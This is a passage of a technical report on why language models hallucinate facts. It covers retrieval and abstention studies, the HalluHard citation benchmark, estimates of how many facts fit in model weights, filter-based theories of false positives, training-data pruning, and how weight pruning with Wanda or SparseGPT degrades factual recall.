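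Joren and colleagues used Gemini 1.5 Pro to automate this judgement, and its labels matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. They then applied it to three sets of questions with accompanying passages. In Musique, a set whose questions require combining several facts, the passages were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

Adding passages generally raised accuracy, but it also made the models abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. The rate fell from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Some of this drop is desirable, since a model should answer once it has the evidence, but the models often gave wrong answers when the passages were insufficient to answer the question. Joren and colleagues suggest that any added text, even if insufficient, may make a model more confident.

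Withholding every answer for which the text is insufficient would also lose many correct ones. The leading models in the study were right on 35% to 62% of such questions. Joren and colleagues think the models got most of these right through parametric knowledge. In other cases, the passage supplied one missing fact and the model recalled the rest, or the question had only two possible answers and the model guessed correctly.

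They got better results by combining the sufficiency judgement with the model's confidence in its answer. Their system uses both to estimate the risk that an answer is wrong, and withholds the answer if the risk is too high. When Gemini 1.5 Pro answered about 70% of the questions in HotPotQA, another of the sets, the combination raised the share of its answers that were right by more than five percentage points compared with withholding the least confident answers. That makes it a valid mitigation in this case. It did not help Gemma 27B on Musique, where the model already got few questions right.

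Better retrieval would not remove all the errors either. Even with sufficient text, the models usually answered incorrectly more often than they abstained. In some cases, the model had the facts it needed but failed to combine them. In others, its answer matched the passage, which conflicted with the reference answer.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones do well on a simpler test of insufficient text. Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, updated in August 2026, uses 204 questions to test whether models invent evidence for a metric that a long document doesn't contain. GPT-5.5 scored 98.1%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 96.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. A model that declined every question would also score high, so the test doesn't measure how often these models overlook a figure that is in the document. A missing figure is also easier to recognise than a passage that answers only part of a question.

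### HalluHard: long answers with citations

Short questions are a limited test of whether a model reads its sources faithfully, because the answer may be a single name in the first search result. Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to test longer answers. It has 950 opening questions, with 250 each about legal cases, research, and medical guidelines, and 200 about programming. One research question asks how survival analysis handles incomplete observations. A second language model reads the conversation and writes a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three turns. Every question comes with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

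For the legal, research and medical questions, Fan and colleagues used 100 conversations from each field and checked up to five claims per response. Their checking system is itself a form of retrieval:

1. A language model extracts individual claims together with their citations.
2. Another model plans searches, with up to five rounds and five candidate sources per round, and stops early if it has enough evidence.
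3. The system opens the most promising web pages and PDFs and keeps the most relevant blocks of text, about 1,500 words at most.
4. A model judges whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't decide, a model that can run its own web searches takes over.

A claim fails if either part is wrong. Fan and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of claims that fail, which differs from the definition used elsewhere in this report. For programming questions, they instead measure the share of responses that contain a nonexistent package, import or function call.

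The table gives the percentages of failures without and then with web search for the two models they tested both ways.

| Field | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 44.8 → 33.0 | 33.5 → 35.6 |
| Research questions | 84.0 → 29.6 | 75.3 → 52.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 85.6 → 29.2 | 74.0 → 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 → 29.0 | 32.2 → 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 → 30.2 | 53.8 → 38.2 |

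Search roughly halved the average for Claude Opus 4.5 and reduced it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. But failures rose slightly for GPT-5.2 on legal cases and for Claude on programming. These increases are small enough that they may be noise.

A failure rate of 30% can include true statements, because a claim fails if the cited source doesn't support it. In a legal citation, even a wrong year or page number counts as a failure. The rate also leaves out false statements without citations, because the system doesn't check them. The judge also makes mistakes. On a sample of more than 120 claims, it agreed with the human annotators on 97.0% of judgements about whether the source existed as cited and 87.9% of those about whether it supported the claim. Two human annotators agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively.

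The conversations also show that a model can repeat errors from its own earlier answers, which stay in the prompt. Failure rates rose from turn to turn in the three fields with citations. In research conversations without search, about 4% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first answer reappeared later. In programming, failures became less common, probably because the questions narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one part of it.

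### Why unsupported claims are harder to remove

Fan and colleagues report the two kinds of failure separately for the research questions. The last column below shows the share of claims that cite a real source that doesn't support them. It is the overall failure rate minus the share of claims with a bad reference.

| Model | Bad reference | Unsupported content | Real source, unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|---|
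| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% | 22.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1% | 73.8% | 47.2% |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4% | 51.6% | 46.2% |

The first two columns overlap because a nonexistent paper can't support a claim. Much of the improvement in content, and nearly all of it for GPT-5.2, therefore came from replacing invented references with real ones. The share of GPT-5.2's claims that cite a real source but aren't supported by it was almost the same with search (46.2%) as without it (47.2%), while Claude's share fell by half.

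Correcting a reference takes much less reading than supporting a claim. A paper's title, authors and year appear on many web pages, so one search result is often enough to confirm them, but the details of its methods and findings may appear only in the full text. Many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the tested models could not open directly from the search results. A model could therefore find the right paper, retrieve only a short extract and fill in the rest from memory.

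In one example, a model correctly cites the SimpleQA paper but claims that the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss the error. Checking the content is slow, even for people. The two annotators needed about ten hours for their sample because they first had to understand the papers.

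Claude's better result may reflect the sources it cited rather than more faithful reading. Fan and colleagues found that it cited more encyclopedic sources, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, and they think this probably explains the difference. An encyclopedia page is easier to open and usually states its facts more plainly. Both models date from late 2025, and a search tool that opens PDFs might remove some of these errors without any change to the model. Fan and colleagues expect more computation and better reading of sources to reduce this kind of failure, but they are less optimistic about obscure facts.

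### Obscure facts and the decision to search

To see when models guess, Fan and colleagues also wrote 350 short questions, some about obscure real things and others about invented ones. For artworks and research papers, they used the same question templates for real and invented items. One question was about the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by Abir Karmakar. Another was about which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian", an invented work attributed to Aisha K. Belmonte. The models abstained more often on the invented items and gave more false answers about the obscure real ones.

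Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented title leaves no consistent trace in the training data, so the model has little to base an answer on. An obscure real title may have left a few traces, enough to make the question seem answerable but not enough to supply the answer. They call this a "dangerous middle zone". The team writes on HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* that models in this zone fill in missing details with the most likely ones. The explanation is plausible, but they did not check it against training data. The comparison also covers only two subjects, with 50 questions of each kind per subject. Models do sometimes invent details about things that don't exist, as with the Hong Kong bookstore in *HalluLens*.

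The pattern creates a problem for systems that search only when the model seems unsure. They would tend to search for invented things, where there is nothing to find, and answer from memory when asked about obscure real things, even though a document could settle the question. Reasoning may help some models detect when they need to search. GPT-5.2 abstained more with reasoning than without it, especially on obscure facts, but DeepSeek's models showed the opposite trend.

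The scoring rule for abstention can also be used to calculate how many points a system loses by not searching. If an answer has a probability *q* of being right from memory and *r* after a search, and the system answers either way, searching raises its expected score by (1 + *L*)(*r* − *q*). The search is worthwhile if this gain outweighs the time and computation it takes. With *L* = 3, raising the chance of being right from 80% to 95% gains 0.6 points. If the chance from memory is only 40%, the gain is 2.2 points. But if the model wrongly estimates that chance at 95%, as it may for an obscure fact, the estimated gain is zero and it will not search.

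Fan and colleagues recommend web search for questions about niche knowledge. A system could apply this by searching whenever a question asks for a specific detail about a little-known subject, however confident the model is, because its confidence is least reliable on such questions. This would take more computation and sometimes bring in misleading pages.

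## Storage limits and pruning the training data

Retrieval is useful because a model's weights can hold only so many facts. If a model's memory is already full, pruning its weights should make it lose facts, while pruning part of the training text might leave more room for the rest.

### How many facts fit in a model's weights

In *Physics of Language Models* (2025, first released in 2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured the storage limit using invented people. They gave each person a random gender, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, turned these details into short English biographies, and trained small models on them from scratch. Random details follow no pattern, so a model can get them right only by storing them. They also have a known size in bits. Picking one of 300 equally likely universities takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2 bits, and all six details about a person take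 47.6 bits.

Researchers used the probabilities that a model gave to the right details to calculate how many bits it must have stored. Models of all sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit per weight when each fact appeared 100 times.

At 2 bits per weight, a model with 1 billion weights could store 2 billion bits, enough for the six facts about each of 42 million people. The table applies the results from the small models to a model of this size.

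| Training text | Bits per weight | People | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies only, each fact 1,000 times | 2 | 42 million | 250 million |
| Biographies only, each fact 100 times | 1 | 21 million | 126 million |
| One part biographies to seven parts junk, each fact 100 times | 0.05 | 1 million | 6 million |

These counts leave out the memory needed for people's names. They also assume that each fact takes about 8 bits, while the title of a research paper would take far more. Most importantly, the first two rows assume that the model learns only biographies. A real model also has to store grammar, programming languages and much else, so 250 million is closer to an upper limit than to a realistic estimate.

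Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could store more knowledge than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain. They guess, without having measured it, that these sources, which they put at 20.5 billion words, hold fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or less than 0.7 bits per word. Another 2024 study, by Lu and others, estimated that memorising Wikidata, a database of facts related to Wikipedia, would take about 1,000 billion weights. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, point out that Lu's models trained for only 50 to 200 passes, although recall kept improving up to about 1,000 passes. The two estimates also cover different sources, but they differ by a factor of more than 100, so the size of model needed to hold an encyclopedia is still very uncertain.

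### Later estimates

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimated a higher figure, about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained models on strings of random tokens and measured how much the models helped compress them. Storing each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits of memorised information, so most of the added precision went unused. Because a random string has no subject that a user could ask about, this figure measures raw memorisation, and the biographies are a better guide to how well models store facts.

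In October 2026, Basareh and colleagues searched for the smallest one-layer model that could memorise every fact in a set. Each fact was a triple, in the same form as (Paris, capital of, France) but with random contents. They tuned the training separately for each case and allowed up to 40,000 passes through the data. For sets of 1,560 to 49,920 facts, the smallest successful models stored between 2.04 and 2.19 bits per weight.

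Basareh and colleagues nevertheless dispute that a model must grow in proportion to the number of facts. In their experiments, the model's width (how many numbers represent each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. But width alone understates how much the model grew, because every person or place had its own token, and the table of token representations grew in step with the data until it held 99% of the weights. When they kept 9,216 facts but reduced the number of people and places from 9,216 to 96, the table shrank and the necessary width rose from 6 to 45, so storage moved from the table to the rest of the model. With the table included, the two models stored about 2.2 and 1.8 bits per weight, close to the 2024 estimate.

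All these experiments used small models and artificial data. In real text, some facts appear millions of times and others hardly at all. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which uses factual questions to estimate the size of models whose developers keep it secret, holds that a model memorises facts above a certain frequency and misses those below it, and that a larger model has a lower cutoff. Accuracy then rises with the logarithm of the number of weights, so each tenfold increase in size adds about the same number of percentage points. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) cites an earlier finding that accuracy depends strongly on how many training documents mention the subject. A model that loses capacity should therefore lose obscure facts first.

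### Why limited memory leads to false positives

Limited memory explains why a model forgets facts, but not why it gives false answers instead of abstaining. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on membership testing, the task of deciding whether an item belongs to a stored set. In their setup, the items are plausible claims, and the set contains the true ones. The model sees every true claim in training and should treat all others as false. The argument about facts seen once therefore doesn't apply, and any remaining errors come from limited memory.

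Computer scientists have long used compact data structures called filters for this task, the best known being the Bloom filter, which dates from 1970. A filter accepts every item in its set, but it also accepts a share *e* of other items, called the false-positive rate. An ideal filter needs log₂(1/*e*) bits per stored item when the set is a tiny part of everything it could contain. Each bit acts like a check that all the stored items pass and half of the others fail. A false-positive rate of 1% therefore takes 6.64 bits per item. Halving the memory replaces *e* with its square root, so a rate of 1% rises to 10%, and a rate of one in a million rises to one in a thousand.

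A filter can also save memory by forgetting. If it wrongly rejects a share *m* of the items in its set, the ideal requirement becomes:

bits per item = (1 − *m*) log₂((1 − *m*)/*e*) + *m* log₂(*m*/(1 − *e*))

With 3.32 bits per item, a filter that misses none of its items has a false-positive rate of 10%. If it may miss half of them, the same memory allows a rate of 0.25%. Limited memory alone doesn't fix the false-positive rate, because the filter can lower it by missing more items. But the rate can't reach zero while the filter still recognises some of its items, unless the number of possible false claims is limited or the memory is unlimited.

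Guo and Li prove a more general result for models that give each claim a confidence score between 0 and 1. It is a rate-distortion theorem, which means that it gives the least memory needed to keep errors below a chosen level. Call the distribution of scores for true claims *P* and the distribution for false claims *Q*. The minimum memory per fact is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

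KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = the average of log₂(*P*(score)/*Q*(score)) over true claims

If true and false claims get the same scores, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the model needs no memory. The more clearly the scores separate the two, the more memory it needs. The theorem applies in the limit where there are very many facts and far more falsehoods. Guo and Li also prove that the minimum is achievable.

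When error is measured by log loss, the usual training loss for probability estimates, the best use of a fixed memory is to give every true claim the same high confidence. Most false claims get zero confidence, but a share *q* of them get exactly the same high confidence as the true ones. The memory per fact equals log₂(1/*q*), so it determines this share.

For example, with 3.32 bits per fact, a model can rule out 90% of false claims but can't distinguish the other 10% from facts. Suppose a test contains equally many true and false claims. Among the claims the model can't rule out, ten are true for every false one, so it minimizes log loss by giving each of them a confidence of 10/11, or 91%. The model is then well calibrated, because 91% of the claims with this score are true. But it also gives 91% confidence to one in ten of the false claims, and no threshold can remove those without removing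 every true claim as well.

Log loss rules out forgetting here because it becomes infinite if the model gives a true claim zero confidence, whereas a confident mistake about a false claim adds a finite loss. The best solution could be quite different under a scoring rule that penalizes false positives heavily and forgetting lightly.

Guo and Li tested the prediction on two-layer models with between 8,767 and 33,085 weights. They trained the models on 15,145 random 15-letter strings that counted as true claims, along with other strings that counted as false. Some false strings did score as high as the true ones. For the model with one weight per string, the separation between the scores corresponded to about 12% more memory than the theoretical minimum for the same errors. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B on 10,000 random ID numbers or real book numbers (ISBNs), and across twelve runs the corresponding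 memory was 14% to 22% above the minimum. The models came fairly close to the theoretical optimum, but the theory should work best for facts like random strings.

### From judging claims to answering questions

A chatbot usually has to produce an answer, and many wrong answers are possible. Suppose a user asks for the birthday of a person the model has never learned about, and the model judges each possible date with a filter whose false-positive rate is 1%. On average, between three and four of the 365 dates would pass. The chance that at least one would pass is 97%, so the model would almost never abstain, even though the filter seems accurate on single claims.

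To bring that chance down to 1%, the filter would need a false-positive rate of about one in 36,500 for each date, which takes 15.2 bits. Picking one date out of 365 takes 8.5 of those bits, and recognising that the model has stored the person's birthday takes 6.6. The model therefore needs extra memory to abstain when it hasn't stored a birthday.

That memory need not be large. If a model stores all six facts about a person together, it has to recognise the person only once. Adding 6.6 bits to the 47.6 for the facts would reduce the capacity of the model with 1 billion weights from 42 million people to 37 million, but the model would then wrongly recognise only 1% of the people it hasn't stored. Each further bit would halve that share. Guo and Li are right that the memory needed to eliminate false positives increases without limit as the number of possible claims grows, but making them rare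 takes fairly little.

The theorem is therefore weak evidence that a model with limited memory must often mislead its users. A more serious problem is that training may not lead a model to use its memory this way, because pretraining text seldom marks a plausible alternative as false. The models in Guo and Li's experiments had the advantage of training on labelled falsehoods. Even so, putting more weight on recognising facts sharply increased their false positives, and Guo and Li recommend that training emphasise rejecting false claims.

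The filter also differs from a real model in ways that matter for pruning:

- **Structure.** Real facts are only partly random. A name may suggest a nationality, which lets a model make a good guess without storing anything.
- **Frequency.** A filter treats all its items alike, while a model stores common facts much more securely than rare ones. Its confidence can therefore help to separate right answers from wrong ones, as the consistency check on GPT-5 did.
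- **Memory in use.** The theorem concerns the memory that a model devotes to a set of facts, which may be much less than its size suggests. The fine-tuning of Qwen used LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights, and those stored only 0.17 to 0.27 bits each.

Because of the last difference, removing half of a model's weights would raise the false-positive rate from 1% to 10% only if it also removed half of the stored bits and the model still tried to recall everything. The filter indicates the direction in which errors should change as memory shrinks, but the size of the change has to be measured.

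### Removing facts so that others fit

If a model's memory is limited, developers can change which facts they train it on. Ye, Feldman and Talwar (2026) found in *Cram Less to Fit More* that leaving some facts out of the training data can help a model learn more facts in total. When the facts in the data contain more information than the model can store, its accuracy falls below what its capacity would allow. Accuracy falls further when the distribution is uneven, with a few facts repeated very often and many repeated rarely.

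A model can use all of its memory and still get most facts wrong. Suppose it can store 8 million bits, and its training data contain 2 million facts, each a choice among 256 equally likely answers. Each fact takes 8 bits, so only half of them fit. If the model stores 4 bits about every fact, it narrows each answer down to 16 candidates and picks the right one about 125,000 times. If it stores 8 bits about half of the facts and nothing about the others, it gets slightly more than 1 million right. The average training loss is 4 bits per fact in both cases, so training to reduce the loss does not favor the second. Removing 1 million facts from the data would let the model store the rest in full.

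Uneven repetition causes a different kind of waste. Suppose a training run shows the model 1 million facts a total of 1 billion times. If it repeats them equally, each fact appears 1,000 times, which was enough for models to store 2 bits per weight in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. If frequency is instead inversely proportional to rank, so that the tenth most common fact appears a tenth as often as the most common one, the top fact appears about 69 million times. Only the top 7% of facts appear at least 1,000 times, and about 30% appear fewer than 100 times.

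Longer training may solve that part of the problem. Basareh and colleagues found that models needed to be a similar size to memorise facts whether the facts were repeated evenly or unevenly. But in their experiments, even the rarest fact appeared in every pass through the data, up to 40,000 times in all, and the models they counted had room for the whole set. Developers of large models can't repeat every obscure fact so often.

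The selection method in *Cram Less to Fit More* uses only the training loss, which is high for a fact when the model gives the right answer a low probability. It aims to do two things:

1. **Limit the number of facts.** The method uses the loss to find facts that take up space without being learnable, and skips them.
2. **Flatten their frequencies.** It gives more emphasis to rarer facts that the model can learn, so that very common ones take up less of the training.

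The method is easy to apply to a large collection of text because nobody has to decide which facts matter. But it therefore selects facts by how well the model can learn them, and users may still need a fact that is hard to learn.

The selection raised accuracy to the capacity limit on partly synthetic data. Ye and colleagues also pretrained GPT2-Small, a model with 110 million weights, on a version of Wikipedia with its facts marked. With selection, the model memorised 1.3 times as many facts about people, places and other entities as it did with standard training. It matched a model with 1.3 billion weights that had trained on all the data. According to the lay summary of *Cram Less to Fit More*, the gain did not harm the model's general language abilities.

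Standard training also used the larger model's capacity inefficiently. At 2 bits per weight, a model with 1.3 billion weights should store about twelve times as much as one with 110 million, but here it learned only about 1.3 times as many facts. Much of its capacity must have gone to other things or stayed unused. Selection might therefore help less in a model that trains long enough to use its capacity well. A result for 110 million weights also may not hold for models thousands of times larger.

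These headline results count facts learned. They do not include a hallucination rate or separate wrong answers from abstentions. If a model answers every question, each additional correct answer replaces a wrong one. For example, if its accuracy on a fixed set of questions rose from 20% to 26%, its wrong answers would fall from 80% to 74%. Unlike abstention, this improvement would not reduce the number of correct answers. But a chatbot that can abstain might have declined many of those questions anyway, and its number of wrong answers could rise or fall.

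There is some reason to expect pruning to reduce hallucination. In the calculation above, the model that stored 4 bits about every fact had 16 plausible candidates for each answer, which is enough to make a guess look reasonable. After pruning, it would store some facts completely and the others not at all. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that models abstain more readily when they have no trace of a subject than when they have a few. However, pruning also adds to the facts a model is missing, and pretraining doesn't teach it to abstain on those. An experiment would have to test the model with and without pruning on both the retained and the removed facts, and allow it to abstain.

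Labelling useful text is another way to protect its facts from competition with junk. In the junk-data experiment, where useful text made up an eighth of the training tokens, Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token at the start of every useful passage, which reduced the loss of capacity from 20-fold to 2-fold. They compare this to putting a website's name in front of each of its pages, which lets the model learn which sources are worth remembering. Repeating the useful facts more often also helped. When each fact appeared 1,000 times, the model stored only 1.3 times less than one trained on each fact 100 times without junk. Labelling keeps the rest of the text available for learning other skills, so it may be a safer first step than pruning when developers are unsure what to remove.

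### How rules compete with facts

Some facts need no space of their own because the model can work them out. If Alice's father is Bob and Bob's mother is Carol, a model that has learned how family relations combine doesn't have to store that Carol is Alice's grandmother. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, extend the theory of membership testing to such cases. They call the facts that no rule can supply atomic, and divide the information that a model retains from its training data into three parts:

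- **Rules**, such as the way two family relations combine into a third.
- **Atomic facts**, such as who Alice's father is.
- **Excess memorisation**, a record of which true statements happened to be in the training data. It adds nothing to the model's knowledge of the world.

All three share one memory. Let *C* be its total size in bits, *R* the part that the rules need and *M* the part that excess memorisation takes up. If a model recognises all of its *n* atomic facts, and these are a tiny share of the plausible claims, its false-positive rate *e* satisfies:

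*e* ≥ 2^(−(*C* − *R* − *M*)/*n*)

The formula for the ideal filter applies to the memory left after rules and excess memorisation. Suppose a model has 10 million bits of memory and 1 million atomic facts to store. If rules and excess memorisation take up 3.36 million bits, each fact gets 6.64 bits, and the false-positive rate is at least 1%. If they take up 6.68 million, each fact gets 3.32 bits, and the rate is at least 10%. A model that uses more memory for rules can therefore become better at reasoning but worse at telling true facts from false ones, even if it memorises nothing useless.

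Xu, Guo and colleagues looked for this competition in small transformers. They kept the number of atomic facts constant and varied how many rule-derived statements they added to the training data. Small and medium-sized models generally made the fewest false positives with an intermediate number of derived statements, while larger models were less sensitive to the number. In a second test, they kept the number of each kind of statement constant and raised the number of rules from 16 to 256 and then 6,400. False positives increased, but less in larger models.

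Which data to prune therefore depends on the model's size. Text that teaches useful rules can be worth the capacity it uses in a large model but leave a small one with too little capacity for facts. Pruning that removes only repetition and noise is more likely to help both.

The experiments support the theory only loosely, because they did not measure how much memory went to each part. They also used a strict definition of a false positive. The threshold for accepting a claim was the model's lowest score for any true fact, so one badly learned fact could let through many false claims. A practical system would set the threshold higher and reject that one fact. Xu, Guo and colleagues note that their combined bound does not yet cover partial recall.

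### Leaving facts to an external store

Developers could also store atomic facts in an external database instead of the model's weights. They would mark the facts in the pretraining text, place them in the database and train the model to write a query wherever it needs a fact. They would exclude the retrieved values from the training loss, so that training would not reward the model for memorising them. Ordinary retrieval, by contrast, starts from a model that has already memorised whatever it could.

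The theory gives reason to expect fewer false answers from such a model. Guo and Li point out that the memory budget is no longer the limiting factor when a system has memory outside its weights, and Xu, Guo and colleagues say the same of their own bound. More of the weights could then hold rules and language skills. The facts take up little space. The 2 billion bits about 42 million people would fit into 250 megabytes, not counting names and indexes.

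The second reason is that a database can store its keys exactly, so it can detect that a person has no entry without the false positives of a compressed filter. The system could then answer "I don't know" without relying on the model's confidence. Correcting an outdated fact would mean changing one entry instead of retraining the model.

These are predictions, because neither team tested a model pretrained in this way. The model could still fail to send a query, confuse two people with the same name, or answer from memory after the database returned nothing. Database entries can be wrong, and many questions don't correspond to a single entry. The model would also store much less knowledge in its parameters, so without its database it would have to abstain on most factual questions.

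## Pruning and other compression of a trained model

In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization*, Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested summaries of supplied documents and found less hallucination after pruning in nearly every comparison. Results for facts recalled from memory are different. The limits on storage suggest that pruning a model's weights should make it lose facts and perhaps invent more answers, and studies of recall mostly do report losses.

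### How the algorithms choose weights

Each layer of a language model takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights and adds up the results. A pruning algorithm gives every weight a score, then sets the lowest-scoring weights to zero until the layer reaches the chosen sparsity.

Magnitude pruning, the oldest of the common methods, scores each weight by its absolute value. It needs no data, but it ignores the inputs, so it may remove a small weight that multiplies a very large input.

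Wanda, published in 2023, takes the inputs into account:

1. Run a sample of ordinary text through the model and record the inputs to each layer.
2. For each input, square its value at every token, add up the squares and take the square root. The result is the input's norm, a measure of its overall strength.
3. Multiply the absolute size of each weight by the norm of its input.
4. Set the weights with the lowest scores to zero and leave the others as they are.

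Suppose a layer has two weights, 0.9 and 0.1, and their inputs have norms of 0.1 and 5. Magnitude pruning removes the second weight because it is smaller. Wanda gives the weights scores of 0.09 and 0.5, so it removes the first. Wanda works better here because removing the first weight changes the layer's output much less.

SparseGPT, also from 2023, adjusts the remaining weights to make up for the ones it removes. It scores a weight *w* as *w*²/*h*, where *h* is the weight's entry on the diagonal of (*XX*ᵀ + λ*I*)⁻¹. *X* contains the recorded inputs, *I* is the identity matrix and λ is a small constant that keeps the inverse computable. The score estimates how much error would remain in the layer's output after the adjustment. If the inputs are unrelated and λ is zero, the score is the square of Wanda's, which gives 0.0081 and 0.25 in the example.

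The two methods differ when inputs are related. If the second input is always 50 times the first, SparseGPT can remove the weight of 0.9 and raise the other from 0.1 to 0.118 without changing the output. Wanda would remove the same weight but leave the other at 0.1. SparseGPT therefore changes the layer's output less but takes more computation.

These methods can remove weights in any pattern, which researchers call unstructured pruning. Graphics processors can skip zeros more easily when the zeros follow a regular pattern, such as 2:4 sparsity, where two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. Chrysostomou and colleagues cite speed gains of 1.54 to 1.79 times for some layers with this pattern. However, the pattern can force an algorithm to remove important weights. If one block of four weights has scores of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and the next has 4, 3, 2 and 1, unstructured pruning to 50% removes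 the whole second block. With 2:4 sparsity, the algorithm must remove the weights scoring 7 and 6 and keep those scoring 4 and 3.

### What the calibration text decides

Wanda and SparseGPT use a sample of text that researchers call "calibration" text, though the term here is unrelated to whether a model's confidence is accurate. The sample is usually 128 passages of 2,048 tokens each from C4, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages. The total of 262,144 tokens is far too few to mention most of the people and places a model has learned about.

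Wanda's scoring gives a reason to expect pruning to remove rare facts first. For example, one input to a layer might have a value of 0.1 at every token, while another has a value of 10 at tokens that mention an obscure composer and zero elsewhere. The first input has a norm of 51.2. If the composer comes up at three tokens, the second has a norm of 17.3, so Wanda gives its weights about a third of the score of equally large weights on the first input. If the composer never comes up, the score is zero, and Wanda removes the weights even if the model could reliably state the composer's birthday before pruning. Real models spread facts over many weights that also serve other purposes, so the effect should be less clear-cut.

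Tests in different languages show a similar effect. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, removed half the weights of Qwen3-8B using Wanda and English calibration text. The model's accuracy fell by 1.1 percentage points on English questions and 21.3 points on Swahili questions. Using calibration text in the same language as the questions recovered much of the loss.

Average scores can hide such damage. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) concludes that pruning only appears robust to the choice of calibration text because researchers average results over many general benchmarks. Across 15 sources of text, those that were harder for the model to predict tended to preserve its general abilities better but its mathematics and coding worse. Developers could add text about subjects that matter to their users, but a short sample can't cover everything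 in an encyclopedia. The algorithm also still has to remove the same number of weights, so protecting some facts puts others at greater risk.

### Recalled facts after pruning

Namburi, Sreedhar and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Compression*, tested magnitude pruning at sparsities from 10% to 90%. They measured factual recall with LAMA, a benchmark in which a model fills in a missing word in a factual statement. Accuracy hardly fell at sparsities up to 30% but dropped rapidly above 50%. They used LAMA only on older models such as BERT, which fill gaps in a sentence instead of writing replies. They tested two chatbots, Vicuna-7B and WizardLM-7B, on common sense and yes-or-no questions, which are a weak test of factual recall.

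Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023), in *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, provided better evidence about models that write text. They pruned two OPT and two LLaMA models, with 13 to 33 billion weights each, and compared the models' accuracy on questions they had to answer from memory with their accuracy on questions whose answers were in the prompt. The hardest reading test was DisentQA, in which the prompt contains a made-up answer that contradicts the real one. The model has to give the made-up answer, so memory can't help. The table shows the highest sparsity at which average accuracy fell by no more than 5% of its original value, such as from 60% to 57%.

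| Questions | Source of the answer | Highest sparsity |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, closed-book | Memory | 30% |
| WebQuestions, closed-book | Memory | 40% |
| TriviaQA with evidence | Prompt or memory | 50% |
| NaturalQuestions with evidence | Prompt or memory | 60% |
| DisentQA | Prompt only | 70% |

Pruning therefore damaged recall well before it damaged reading. Jin and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared OPT models of different sizes, each trained separately on the same amount of text. Closed-book accuracy was more than 5% lower with 13 billion weights than with 30 billion. When the models were given the evidence, accuracy with 6.7 billion weights was still within 5% of accuracy with 30 billion. They suggest that the number of weights a model needs grows with the number of facts it has to recall, while a small set of weights may be enough to use whatever is in the prompt.

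They also pruned LLaMA-13B's feed-forward and attention layers separately. Removing 60% of the weights in the feed-forward layers, which process each token on its own, reduced accuracy on TriviaQA by 14% more than removing 60% of the weights in the attention layers. Namburi and colleagues found the opposite for their two chatbots, but they weren't testing recall.

These models are now old, but *Fragile Knowledge, Robust Instruction-Following* (2025) describes a similar loss in newer ones. It reports how two Llama 3.2 models did on MMLU's multiple-choice questions after their layers were made narrower. At the most severe setting, the larger model's accuracy fell from 56.1% to 25.9%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The title also describes instruction-following as "robust" to this kind of pruning. This combination is bad for a chatbot, because a model that still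 follows instructions may keep answering questions about facts it has lost.

The same model's score on TruthfulQA, the benchmark about popular misconceptions, rose from 39.2% to 45.7%. *Fragile Knowledge* attributes the rise to the scoring rather than to greater truthfulness. It uses the MC2 version of TruthfulQA, which measures how much of a model's probability goes to the true answers on a list. If a list has two true answers and three false ones, a model that gives all five the same probability scores 40%, more than the intact model's average. A model can therefore gain points by becoming less sure of popular misconceptions, even if it has also become less sure of everything else.

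### Answers a pruned model can recognise but not give

Multiple-choice tests can also hide damage from pruning. Wen and colleagues pruned half the weights of Qwen3-8B, then tested it on questions that the unpruned model could answer both in its own words and by choosing from four options. The pruned model could still choose the right option but could no longer produce the answer itself for 12% of these questions in English, 39% in Swahili and 50% in Bengali.

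In these failures, pruning had usually moved the right answer down the model's ranking without removing it. A model normally writes its most probable token, and the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 in a vocabulary of about 152,000. Pruning lowered ordinary accuracy across the languages from 46.9% to 37.8%, but the chance that at least one of ten randomly sampled answers was right hardly changed (57.0% before and 56.3% after). Adding one solved example to the prompt reduced the gap between the original and pruned models in Swahili from 23.5 points to 5.5.

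Some failures may be less serious than they look. Asked when the Azores were discovered, for example, the original model answered "Around 1427" and the pruned model answered "the 15th century". Wen and colleagues count the second answer as wrong, although it is only less precise. Every prompt included a passage with the answer, so the experiment tested reading and writing more than recall. In smaller Qwen models, pruning damaged recognition at least as much as production, which suggests that these models lost more of the information altogether.

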